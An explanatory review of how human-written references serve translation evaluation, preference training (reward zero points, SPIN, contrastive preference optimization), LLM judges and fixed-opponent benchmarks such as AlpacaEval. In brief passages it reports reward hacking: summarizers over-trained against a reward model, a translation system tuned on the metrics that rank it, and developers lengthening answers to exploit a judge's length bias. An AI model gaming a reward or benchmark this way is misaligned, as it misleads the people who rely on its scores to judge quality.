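The most detailed method of marking errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. The score is the sum of the penalty points, usually 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so a lower score is better.

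### From first place to ninth

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the MQM results from 2022 to 2024. The scores below are average penalty points per segment, which is a sentence or a short passage. They can't be compared across languages or years, because the texts and annotators differed.

| | Place of the reference | Segments with a marked error | Score: reference | Score: best system |
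|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | 1st of 16 | 30.3% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| second reference | 3rd of 16 | 35.6% | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 2022, English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 2022, English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| 2023, English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% | 3.09 | 3.81 |
| 2023, Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 2023, Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% | 4.86 | 2.10 |
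| 2024, English to German | 6th of 19 | 41.9% | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| second reference | 9th of 19 | 47.6% | 2.23 | 1.69 |
| 2024, English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 2024, Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% | 1.38 | 1.25 |

A human reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Some of the leads were small, for both humans and systems. In 2024, Claude 3.5 beat the Japanese to Chinese reference by 0.13 points, or about one minor error in every eight segments. The human lead for English to Chinese in 2022 was only slightly larger.

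Better systems only partly explain the references' fall in the rankings. In 2023, the Chinese to English reference already ranked 12th of 16, with more than twice the best system's penalty points, while the references for the other two language pairs came first. The Chinese to English reference was a poor translation, so a reference's rank depends heavily on who wrote it.

The share of reference segments with a marked error ranged from 19% to 87% across all three years, and from 19% to 48% in 2024. These shares alone are a weak measure of quality. The 2022 English to Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and still came first, while the 2024 English to Spanish reference had the lowest share and came eighth. Three annotators, instead of one, marked each segment of the English to Chinese texts, which probably raised the share. Kim and colleagues warn that the shares reflect annotation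 practice as much as reference quality.

Even careful annotators miss many errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review their own error annotations of news texts from the 2023 campaign. The translators deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. A ranking can still be correct if annotators miss errors at the same rate in every translation, but a count of errors in the reference is probably too low.

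### The references recover in 2025

In 2025, human references ranked first in both of the language pairs that annotators judged with MQM, even though the systems were stronger than before. The Japanese to Chinese reference, second the year before, ranked first alone, with 3.5 penalty points against 4.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The English to Korean reference tied for first with two systems. The full title of *REBEAL* says that human references "are no longer the best translation", but the paper covers results only through 2024.

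For the other languages, annotators marked errors and then gave each segment a score from 0 to 100. Here the references came first for English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. The Icelandic reference scored 87.5, almost ten points ahead of the best system. In all, human references were in the top group for six of the 15 language pairs that had one. They did worst for English to Chinese, where the reference placed between 11th and 13th, and also fell well behind for Czech to German and English to Russian. (Kocmi and colleagues give a range of places when the differences are too small to be statistically reliable.)

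It isn't clear why the references did better in 2025. The organizers deliberately chose harder texts for news, speech and social media, which may have hurt the systems more than the human translators. They may also have hired better translators for some languages. A shortage of training data probably held the systems back in Icelandic and Estonian, but it can't explain the results for Japanese, or why Gemini came first in Bhojpuri, an Indian language for which systems have much less data.

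English to Japanese and English to Chinese used the same source texts, and Microsoft recruited the annotators for both, yet the human reference came first in one and around 12th in the other. The agencies may have differed, but so did the annotators and the languages, and agreement between annotators was low for both (correlations of 0.28 and 0.23). Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that some of the references' low places may reflect annotators' tastes in style and vocabulary. For Czech to German, where the reference placed between ninth and 12th, a single annotator did all the annotation, so that person's taste could have had a large effect.

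Some places in the ranking mean very little. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the human reference came second with 9.6 out of 100, behind Gemini with 9.8. Either the professional translation was nearly unusable or the annotators applied a standard that nobody could meet.

Another drawback of marking errors is that a translator loses points for mistakes but earns none for an elegant solution. For English to Serbian, a researcher with translation experience therefore re-marked nine versions of each of 40 documents, noting exceptionally idiomatic passages as well as errors. About 4% of the words in the human translation were in such passages, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini and around 1% or less for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. A mid-ranked system called GemTrans had the highest share, 5.7%, but also made many grammatical errors. When both errors and idiomatic passages were counted,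 Gemini still came first of the nine, and the human translation came third, after placing sixth in the official ranking.

### Metrics with a faulty answer key

A mistake in the reference can distort the scores that reference-based metrics give to every system. Kim and colleagues tested this with human-corrected German, Chinese and Korean translations of 705 English segments. They introduced seven kinds of error into these references, including typing errors, an extra sentence, a reversed negation and a different person's name. A metric then scored the same machine translation against both the clean and the damaged reference. Since the translation hadn't changed, the damaged reference should not have given it a higher score.

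For five of the seven kinds of damage, this happened in at most 7% of segments with any of the five reference-based metrics. The two strongest metrics, XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, were trained on human error markings. They did a little worse when the reference was in the wrong language, giving higher scores in 12% and 14% of segments.

The metrics did worst with names. One example changes "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" to "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited", an error any reader who checked the source would notice. In 27% of segments, XCOMET-XXL scored the translation higher when the reference had the wrong name than when it had the right one. MetricX-24-XXL did so in 23%. These rates rose to 38% and 30% for the segments with the fewest swapped names. Those segments are more realistic, because 87% of the real reference segments with a marked name error had only one.

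chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, gave a higher score in 98% of segments, by an average of 43 points out of 100. This is hard to believe. Replacing a name in the reference should normally remove matches with the translation, and a changed name alone could hardly add 43 points. The increase was also largest where the fewest names had changed. That is what one would expect if the rest of the damaged reference had somehow become much closer to the translation than the clean one was. A language model, GPT-5.5, wrote the versions with swapped names, and it may have altered other wording as well. If so, the figures for the stronger metrics may also be too high.

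Kim and colleagues then ranked nine translation systems using both clean and damaged references. Swapping names in the references changed the order of up to eight of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, and of one to three pairs under the two strongest metrics. Real references should change the rankings much less, because name errors made up only 3% to 15% of the marked errors in the three reference sets that listed them separately.

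Metrics that use no reference avoid this problem but have others. WMT's automatic ranking for 2025 combined metrics with and without references, and it ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it using some of the same kinds of metric, much as OpenAI's over-trained summarizers had learned to score well with a reward model. For Egyptian Arabic, annotators gave this top-ranked system 3.2 out of 100 and the human reference 78.5. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that metrics without a reference would probably miss.

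### Making stronger references

The poor Chinese to English reference from 2023 was also part of an experiment at Google. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, commissioned a new professional translation of the same texts, then had people or a model correct it. They did the same with the output of the best system from the 2023 campaign. The model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which received feedback on where the errors were and rewrote the text. Expert raters scored every version with MQM:

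| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 5.63 | 2.80 |
| New human translation | 2.05 | 3.79 |
| with corrections by one person | 1.91 | 3.53 |
| with corrections by two people in turn | 1.82 | 3.70 |
| with corrections by a model | 1.82 | 2.76 |
| Best system | 2.22 | 3.30 |
| with corrections by one person | 1.87 | 2.98 |
| with corrections by a model | 1.94 | 3.36 |

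For Chinese to English, hiring other translators improved the reference far more than the model's corrections did. The new translation had 3.58 fewer penalty points per segment than the original, and the corrections removed another 0.23. The original reference was so poor that a middle-ranked system, with a score of 3.98, did better. Comparing only that reference with the best system would have made machines look far better than people, although a competent translator was slightly better than the best system.

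Paying for a second translation does not reliably solve the problem, however. The new German translation was worse than both the original reference and the best system, and it matched the original reference only after the model corrected it.

People and models seem to be better at correcting each other's work than their own. Human editors changed 68% of the segments in the best system's German translation but only 35% in the new human one, although the human one had the worse score. The model reduced major errors in the human translation by 28%, while human editors reduced them by only 3%. Human editors did better than the model on the system's translation, where the model's corrections increased major errors by 8.5%. Liu, Riley and colleagues suggest that editors overlook mistakes in human writing because its patterns are familiar to them.

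The mixed methods were also cheaper. Counting only human labor, and assuming that correcting a text costs 60% as much as translating it, having a person correct the best system's output costs 0.6 times as much as a new human translation. A new translation with two rounds of human corrections costs 2.2 times as much. The corrected system output and the human translation with the model's corrections were the only two versions in the statistically best group for both languages.

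A strong reference therefore needs a good first translation and an editor who makes different kinds of mistakes from the translator. This approach is good for producing accurate training examples or a better answer key, but it causes a problem for metrics that compare wording, because a corrected text keeps much of its original phrasing. The human-corrected version of the best system's German output still scored 81 out of 100 for similarity to the uncorrected version. Used as a reference, it would favor that system and others with similar phrasing.

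Translations made jointly by people and models also can't show how well people translate on their own. WMT (2026) now encourages its translators to start from machine output, and many of this year's language pairs will have no human reference at all. In describing a companion task on automatic metrics, WMT says it expects all existing references to be machine translations that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed. The results, due at the conference in Budapest in November, will show how the systems compare with corrected machine output. The 2025 results may be the last in the series to compare systems with people translating from scratch.

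## Human-written answers in preference training

Some developers who train models on preferences still use human-written answers, but only to set the zero point of the reward scale, which does no harm once the model writes better than people. Others automatically label the human answer as the better one in every pair, which can make a good model worse.

### Moving the zero point

After training their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues shifted its scores so that the Reddit references averaged 0. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They shifted the scores so that the demonstrations, which are answers contractors wrote to show the model what to do, averaged 0.

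The shift can't affect the training of the reward model, which uses only differences between scores. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, but in InstructGPT's training the shift still doesn't change which version of the model is best. Each attempt consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward, so adding a constant b to every reward raises the model's average reward by exactly b, whatever it writes. If one version averages 1.3 and another 1.1, adding 5 gives 6.3 and 6.1, and the first is still 0.2 ahead. The penalty for straying from the imitation-trained model stays the same.

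The individual training steps also stay the same on average. Each step makes a sampled answer y more likely, in proportion to its reward. The constant adds b times the average of ∇ ln p(y), the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make y more likely. That average is zero:

Σ p(y) · ∇ ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so training can't make all of them more likely. In a small batch, the updates don't cancel exactly, so a large constant in the reward would add some noise. Both projects also trained a second network to predict the reward. This reduces the noise because each answer then counts as good or bad relative to the prediction.

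The argument requires every answer to receive the full constant exactly once. Stiennon and colleagues met this condition by rewarding only complete summaries and not discounting the reward for length. With a discount of 1% per token, a constant of 5 would add 3.9 points to the reward for a 24-token summary but only 3.1 for a 48-token one, and the model would learn to write shorter summaries.

### What a positive reward means

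A reward of 0 is the average for one set of human answers, so a positive reward doesn't necessarily mean that a summary is better than one written by a person. A summary that scores 0.5 is worse than the reference for the same post if that reference scores 2.

Scores for different posts may not be comparable, because raters only compared summaries of the same post. Subtracting the score of the post's reference summary is safer, because it cancels any constant shared by all scores for that post.

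Rewards from two different reward models are even harder to compare. The Reddit references came from casual writers who never saw the raters' instructions. InstructGPT's demonstrations came from the same team of about 40 contractors who ranked the model's answers, and they probably set a higher standard. Suppose answers like the contractors' would beat casual ones 73% of the time, a difference of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A reward 0.5 above the contractors' average would then equal one 1.5 above the casual writers' average. Even this conversion assumes that a point represents the same strength of preference on both models' scales, which it may not if one group of raters was more consistent.

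InstructGPT's zero point is also uncertain because its reward model learned from rankings of model outputs, apparently with no human demonstrations among them. Its scores for human writing were therefore partly extrapolation. The Reddit reward model, by contrast, had learned from many comparisons that included human references. For the reasons above, a poor estimate of the human average would not have affected InstructGPT's training, but it would mislead anyone who used 0 as a measure of human performance.

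### When the human answer always wins

Hu and colleagues rejected the shortcut of pairing each reference with a model's output and assuming the reference is better. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a training method based on the same shortcut.

SPIN starts with a model that has already learned from the dataset by imitation. The model writes a new answer y′ to each prompt, and training teaches it to prefer the dataset's answer y:

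loss = ln(1 + exp(−λ · [ln(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) − ln(p_new(y′) / p_old(y′))]))

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities the model assigns to an answer before this round and now, and λ controls how far the model moves from its earlier version. The loss falls as y becomes more likely relative to y′. In the next round, the updated model writes the losing answers. The formula is nearly the same as in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The main difference is that DPO needs a person or another model to decide which answer is better.

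Chen and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this process stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. Any given answer is then equally likely to appear as the winner or the loser, so the pushes to raise and lower its probability cancel. At that point the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, and no change to the model can lower it.

A model that is better than the dataset would therefore get worse. With perfect training, each round gives

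p_next(y) ∝ p_old(y) · (p_data(y) / p_old(y))^(1/λ)

where p_data(y) is how often an answer occurs in the dataset. Suppose answers differ only in whether they contain a certain mistake, which people make 10% of the time and the model 2% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's error rate rises to 4.5% after one round and 6.8% after two, and it keeps rising towards 10%.

If raters would prefer the model's answer 70% of the time, labels that automatically favor the human-written answer contradict them on 70% of pairs, while random labels would contradict them on about half. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to reward whatever distinguishes human writing from the model's, including typing errors.

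Automatically labeling the human reference as the better summary becomes unreliable well before raters prefer the model's summaries more than half the time. On Reddit posts, raters preferred an imitation-trained model's summaries to the references in 43% of comparisons, so these labels would have been wrong on 43% of pairs.

Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a model with seven billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts from a dataset the model had already been trained on. Its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, whereas two further passes of ordinary imitation added less than one point. The first round added about 2.7 points and the second 1.3, and later gains shrank towards zero, as one would expect if the model was approaching the dataset's level.

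However, OpenAI's models wrote those winning answers. Chen and colleagues call the answers human, but they also describe the dataset as dialogues that its compilers generated with those models. In one example, the winning answer to a question about commuting in Southampton begins "I don't have access to current data", while the smaller model invents percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. The automatic label was probably right most of the time because a stronger model had written the winning answers. The experiments provide little evidence about what SPIN does with human answers that the model can already beat.

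Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of target answers limits how well the model can perform. They suggest letting the target change during training.

### Letting the reference compete

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, dropped the assumption that the reference is best. They trained ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, on about 2,000 sentences in each of ten language directions. Every sentence had three translations: the dataset's reference, one by ALMA and one by GPT-4. They scored all three with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two automatic metrics that need no reference. They used the translation with the highest average score as the preferred example and the one with the lowest as the rejected example, and discarded the third.

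The reference came first for only 17% to 27% of sentences, depending on the language, although one would expect a third if all three translations were equally good. The metrics often scored the models' translations above the reference, especially for translations into English:

| Share of sentences on which the model beat the reference | Into English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | From English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
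|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 73% | 60% | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 54% | 49% | 38% |

The difference between directions probably has a lot to do with how the dataset, FLORES-200, was made. It contains sentences from English websites and human translations of them into other languages. So when a model translates from Chinese into English, the "reference" is the original English sentence, and the Chinese text is the human translation.

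Xu and colleagues' example of a faulty reference is the English sentence "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years". Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the original sentence is about the fifth electoral council (CEP) formed under him. Both models wrote that Martelly had been selected for the council for the fifth time, because they faithfully translated a mistake in the Chinese. Xu and colleagues consider these translations better than the reference because they spell out the abbreviation. The results for translation from English are a better test of human translators, and there the references won more often than not.

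Xu and colleagues then trained ALMA with this loss, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)):

loss = −ln σ(β · [ln p(y_best) − ln p(y_worst)]) − ln p(y_best)

The first term makes the preferred translation more likely relative to the rejected one. The second trains the model to imitate the preferred translation, whether a person or a model produced it. Unlike DPO, the method doesn't need a second copy of the model for comparison, which saves memory and time.

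For translation from English, ALMA's average KIWI-XXL score rose from 82.7 to 85.7, ahead of GPT-4's 83.8 and the references' 83.5. Training it only to imitate the preferred translations, without using the rejected ones, left the score at 82.4. The quality of the rejected translations also mattered, since the score reached only 83.1 when the researchers replaced them with copies of the preferred translations damaged by deleting and swapping words. A human reference can therefore be useful in training even when another translation is preferred, because the model can learn from it how a good translation falls short of a better one.

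Using the same metrics to choose the training examples and judge the results is risky, because the gains may reflect the metrics' biases. Xu and colleagues argue that metric bias alone can't explain the gains, because imitation and DPO did not produce them with the same data. This isn't very convincing, since a more effective training method would also be better at exploiting a metric's mistakes. Their stronger evidence is that training on one metric's choices also improved scores on the others, including one from a different family.

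Four bilingual speakers also rated ALMA's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from before and after the training. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6. The new translation won 37.5% of the comparisons and the old one 22.2%, with the rest tied. This supports the claim that the model really improved. But the speakers didn't rate the references, so the test doesn't show whether people would agree with the metrics about how often the references were worse.

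### From writing answers to choosing them

Developers can avoid the question of whether the human answer is better by leaving human answers out of the comparisons. Anthropic did this for its early assistants by having crowdworkers choose between two model responses to each prompt (*Constitutional AI*, 2022).

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes that earlier project. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each step. The researchers retrained the models about once a week and sent the new versions back to the crowdworkers. Unlike a fixed collection of human answers, the answers being compared therefore improved along with the model.

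Anthropic used human-written answers in its evaluation instead. The company hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave high-quality, helpful and honest answers. Crowdworkers preferred the model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time, a lead of 0.28 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The result is more impressive than its size suggests because these writers, unlike the Reddit posters, were trying to do the task well. But only the model had been trained on crowdworkers' preferences. Bai and colleagues also urge caution because the result may not represent performance on real-world tasks, and nobody was trying to make the model fail.

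For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts and ranked answers to more than twice as many, about 33,000. For each prompt in the ranking set, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gives six to 36 comparisons, or at least roughly 200,000 across the set.

After one pass through the human-written demonstrations, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen. But Ouyang and colleagues found that further passes kept improving its reward scores and the raters' opinion of its answers. They made 16 passes and used the reward model to choose the final version. Even while the model was learning only by imitation, predicting what a person would write was a somewhat different goal from writing what people prefer.

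The study also found some evidence that such models don't merely learn the habits of the people who train them. A separate group of raters, who produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training group did. When the researchers trained reward models on some raters' preferences and tested them on others', accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. But both groups came from the same hiring agencies, so these results are weaker evidence of how other people would judge.

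Meta similarly moved effort from writing answers to labeling preferences. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that they did this because their fine-tuned model's answers could often compete with those written by people. This makes sense if annotators can recognize a better answer than they would write themselves. A developer can therefore stop paying for new demonstrations before its model is clearly better than the writers, because another comparison of two good answers may already teach the model more than another demonstration.

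### References as information for a judge

A reference can also help a judge compare two other answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using language models as judges. They gave 11 open models pairs of answers that people had compared, and counted how often each model chose the same answer as the people. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the references.

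With a standard prompt and no reference, the judges averaged 72.3%. They averaged 74.0% when the reference was added to an existing prompt that gave little advice on how to use it. The researchers' own prompt, which told the judge to check facts against the reference and consider how the reference met the request, raised the average to 79.1%. A version of that prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so most of the improvement came from combining the reference with instructions for using it.

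Asking the judges only to pick the answer closer to the reference gave 77.7%. That is still well above the results without a reference, but treating the reference as evidence seems to work better than treating it as a text to match.

Weak judges gained the most from references. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o gained less than one point from references it had written itself, which is unsurprising because they gave it little new information. However, human-edited references helped the strongest judges on a set of deliberately misleading examples, so people may still be able to improve a judge's decisions even if raters wouldn't prefer their answers to the model's.

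Shi and colleagues then used references to train models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40. The same number of human answers would cost $240,000 at $4 each, the rate freelancers received for short news summaries. The researchers first trained a smaller model to imitate the DeepSeek answers. That model then wrote five answers to each instruction and compared every pair using the reference. Finally, it was trained with DPO on the best and worst of the five.

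This avoids SPIN's assumption. The model never learns that the reference is better than its own answer, because the reference isn't in the pair. The table gives the scores of the version based on Llama-3-8B on two tests of general helpfulness, in which a language model compares its answers with GPT-4's:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of DeepSeek-V3's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 |
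| followed by DPO, judging by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| followed by DPO, judging its own answers without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| followed by DPO, judging its own answers with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |

The reference helped much more when a judge could consult it than when ROUGE scored answers against it. Judging with references still beat judging without them when GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, wrote the references, but the advantage was uneven, at 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Language models scored both tests, so it's hard to know how much of these gains human raters would notice.

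The experiments also do not test what happens once a model writes better answers than its references. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references, scored 84.8 and 94.9 on the two tests, so its answers were still better than those of the model trained with them. The judge's instructions discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which is sensible when the extra content is padding or invention but would penalize a better answer that adds a correct and useful point the reference missed.

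## Comparing every model with one fixed opponent

A developer may train dozens of versions of a model in a year and want to know which is best. The usual shortcut is to have raters compare every version with one opponent, and then to rank the versions by win rate. OpenAI did this with the Reddit references when it tracked its over-trained summarizers, and GDPval does it with the work of professionals. The shortcut works less and less well as models get further ahead of the opponent, so human references become less useful for ranking models once models overtake them.

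Comparing 20 models with each other takes 190 pairings, and comparing M models takes M(M − 1)/2. Comparing each model with one fixed opponent takes only 20 pairings for 20 models, and a twenty-first model adds one more. This saves a lot of work if each pairing needs judgments on several hundred texts. A model's win rate also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, so old results remain usable when new models arrive.

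### How a weak opponent loses resolution

Suppose raters compare a model with the reference n times and the model wins a share p. The standard error of that win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the Bradley–Terry scale, the model's score is s = ln(p/(1 − p)), and a small change in p changes s by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the score:

standard error of s ≈ 1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

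For a win rate p, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the log-odds of winning is therefore 0.06 at 50%, 0.15 at 95% and 0.32 at 99%.

This loss is easy to miss because published tables usually give the standard error in percentage points, and that error shrinks as the win rate approaches 100%. In the first version of Li, Zhang and colleagues' *AlpacaEval* (2023), GPT-4 beat the fixed opponent, an older model, on 95.3% of the 805 instructions, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The small open model Vicuna 13B beat it on 70.4%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. GPT-4's standard error is less than half of Vicuna's in percentage points, but about twice as large on the Bradley–Terry scale (about 0.17 against 0.08).

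Now take two models whose scores differ by 0.4. In a direct match, raters would prefer the stronger one 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need d to be about 2.8 times its standard error. A direct match then takes (2.8/0.4)² / (0.6 × 0.4), or about 200 comparisons. With a common opponent, both scores are uncertain and their variances add, so each model needs

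n = (2.8/d)² · [1/(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(p₂(1 − p₂))]

comparisons, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' win rates against the reference:

| Weaker model's win rate | Stronger model's win rate | Texts on which only one of them beats the reference | Comparisons needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 400 |
| 70% | 78% | 39% | 520 |
| 90% | 93% | 16% | 1,300 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 8% | 2,500 |
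| 99% | 99.3% | 1.7% | 12,000 |

The fourth column follows from the third. A text doesn't help distinguish two models if both beat the reference on it or both lose to it. Among the texts where only one model wins, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the stronger one wins 60% of the time, as in a direct match. Researchers therefore need about 200 of these texts in every case. If half of all texts are of this kind, 400 comparisons per model are enough, but if only 1.7% are, researchers need 12,000.

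A moderately weak reference requires few extra comparisons. The Reddit references lost to OpenAI's larger preference-trained model 70% of the time, and at that rate each model needs only 30% more comparisons than it would against an evenly matched opponent. The number needed starts to rise steeply when the reference loses around 90% of the time.

These figures assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that judgments are independent, and that raters make no slips. Slips hardly affect the results of a close match, but they matter a lot in a lopsided one. If raters choose at random in 2% of comparisons, half of those choices go to the reference. A model that should lose 1% of the time then loses about 2%, with about half of those losses due to random choices, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 12,000 to about 27,000.

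The figures also depend on the references being equally good, which they never are. A model that wins 95% of the time overall may win 99% against the weaker half of the references and 91% against the stronger half. Comparisons with the stronger half then carry about eight times as much information, so researchers could drop the weaker half and lose little information. But they would have to pick the strong references by an independent grade. If they kept the references that had beaten an earlier model, they would keep many that had won by luck.

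### Twenty-two models as opponents

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of opponent matters. They used the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, of which 500 are difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and 250 are requests for creative writing. Twenty-two models had answered every prompt. Five other language models, serving as judges, each compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, making 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in total.

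These comparisons produced a full ranking of the models for each judge. The researchers then ranked the models again using only the comparisons that involved one model, the anchor. They repeated this with every model as the anchor and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each ranking agreed with the full one.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a tau of 0.957, or five of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a tau of 0.818, or 21 pairs in the wrong order. Results were best with anchors from the middle of the ranking and worsened toward both ends.

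The evidence against strong anchors is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones. All five judges gave their least accurate ranking when o3 was the anchor. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models by DeepSeek-V3's ranking, was a poor anchor for three judges, with a tau of about 0.83. It worked fairly well for the other two (0.92 and 0.91), but the judges ranked the models somewhat differently, so those two may not have ranked it so low.

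Human references that models have overtaken are weak anchors, so the low end of the curve matters more here. A smaller test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which ranked 11 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, shows the low end more clearly. The worst anchor by far was Falcon 40B, an old open model, with a tau of 0.600. Using it put 11 of the 55 model pairs in the wrong order, compared with one pair for each of the two best anchors.

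The researchers call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts when comparing each with the anchor. Averaged over all pairs of models, the share of informative prompts ranged from 45% with o3 as the anchor to 61% with o3-mini. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Anchors with more informative prompts generally gave more accurate rankings, and the informative share accounts for about 59% of the variation in tau.

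These shares look high next to the 50% in the table above, which is the most to expect from an evenly matched opponent. The judges chose among five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win, so a prompt also counted as informative if one model lost to o3 narrowly and the other lost clearly. Some of the differences must also have been noise in the judges' verdicts, which this kind of measure can't separate from real differences between models.

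Even with the best anchor, the benchmark was too small to distinguish models of similar quality. A one-sided test requires 617 informative prompts to detect a model that comes out ahead on 55% of them. Getting that many takes about 1,000 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,400 with o3, but the benchmark has 750. Taking the strength of each verdict into account reduces the number needed, but an average anchor would still require 930.

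These experiments used AI models as judges and model outputs as anchors, so any conclusion about human raters and human references is an inference. The arithmetic supports it, because p(1 − p) shrinks in the same way whoever writes or judges the texts. But the loss could be larger or smaller with people. Raters who often disagree with one another will keep win rates further from 100%, and a set of human references probably includes some that are still hard to beat long after models surpass the average one.

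A ranking can also match the AI judge's full ranking without matching people's preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their results with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and choose between two anonymous models' answers. DeepSeek-V3's full ranking, based on comparing every pair of models, had a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking. Some single-anchor rankings agreed slightly better with the human ranking, but the one with o3 as the anchor had a tau of 0.324, the lowest of all.

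An anchor is "mediocre" relative to the models under test. As models improve, evaluators need a stronger anchor, but changing the anchor means old and new results are no longer on the same scale.

### What happened when benchmarks changed opponents

AlpacaEval first compared every model with text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. GPT-4 beat it 95% of the time, Anthropic's Claude 88% and ChatGPT 86%, which left little room for higher scores. On January 3, 2024, Li and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo "to make the benchmark more challenging", as they wrote in the documentation.

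*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's win rate fell from 95.3% to 23.6% between versions of the benchmark, although the model had not become worse. Anyone who compared a score from December with one from February without checking the version would have wrongly concluded that it had.

If nothing but the opponent had changed, the Bradley–Terry model would offer a simple conversion, because every model's score would move down by the same amount, namely the distance between the two opponents. Two models with results in both versions show that this doesn't work:

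| | Win rate: old version | New version | Score: old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 3.0 | −1.2 | −4.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% | −1.0 | −3.6 | −2.6 |

The two changes differ by 1.6, far more than chance would produce with 805 instructions. The developers had also replaced the judge, GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo, and had started averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting its choices. Either of these could have caused much of the difference. Separating their effects from that of the new opponent would require the same judge's verdicts against both opponents.

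With a single judge, a regression can partly replace such extra comparisons. Dubois and colleagues fitted one to AlpacaEval's results, with terms for the quality of the model and its opponent, the difference in length between their answers, and the difficulty of each instruction. According to the documentation, it can also predict how a model would do against a different opponent. But that prediction relies on the same kind of additive scale, so it would be wrong wherever the scale is wrong.

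A new opponent's style, including the length of its answers, also affects win rates. GPT-4's answers were a third shorter than those of its opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge favored long answers. When Dubois and colleagues estimated the result at equal length, GPT-4's win rate rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. They also had GPT-4 Turbo compete with its own ordinary answers. It won 64.3% of the time when asked to write in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise. The correction for length reduced this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Developers can exploit an unchanging opponent by finding out how long its answers are and making theirs a little longer. They can do the same with a fixed set of human references.

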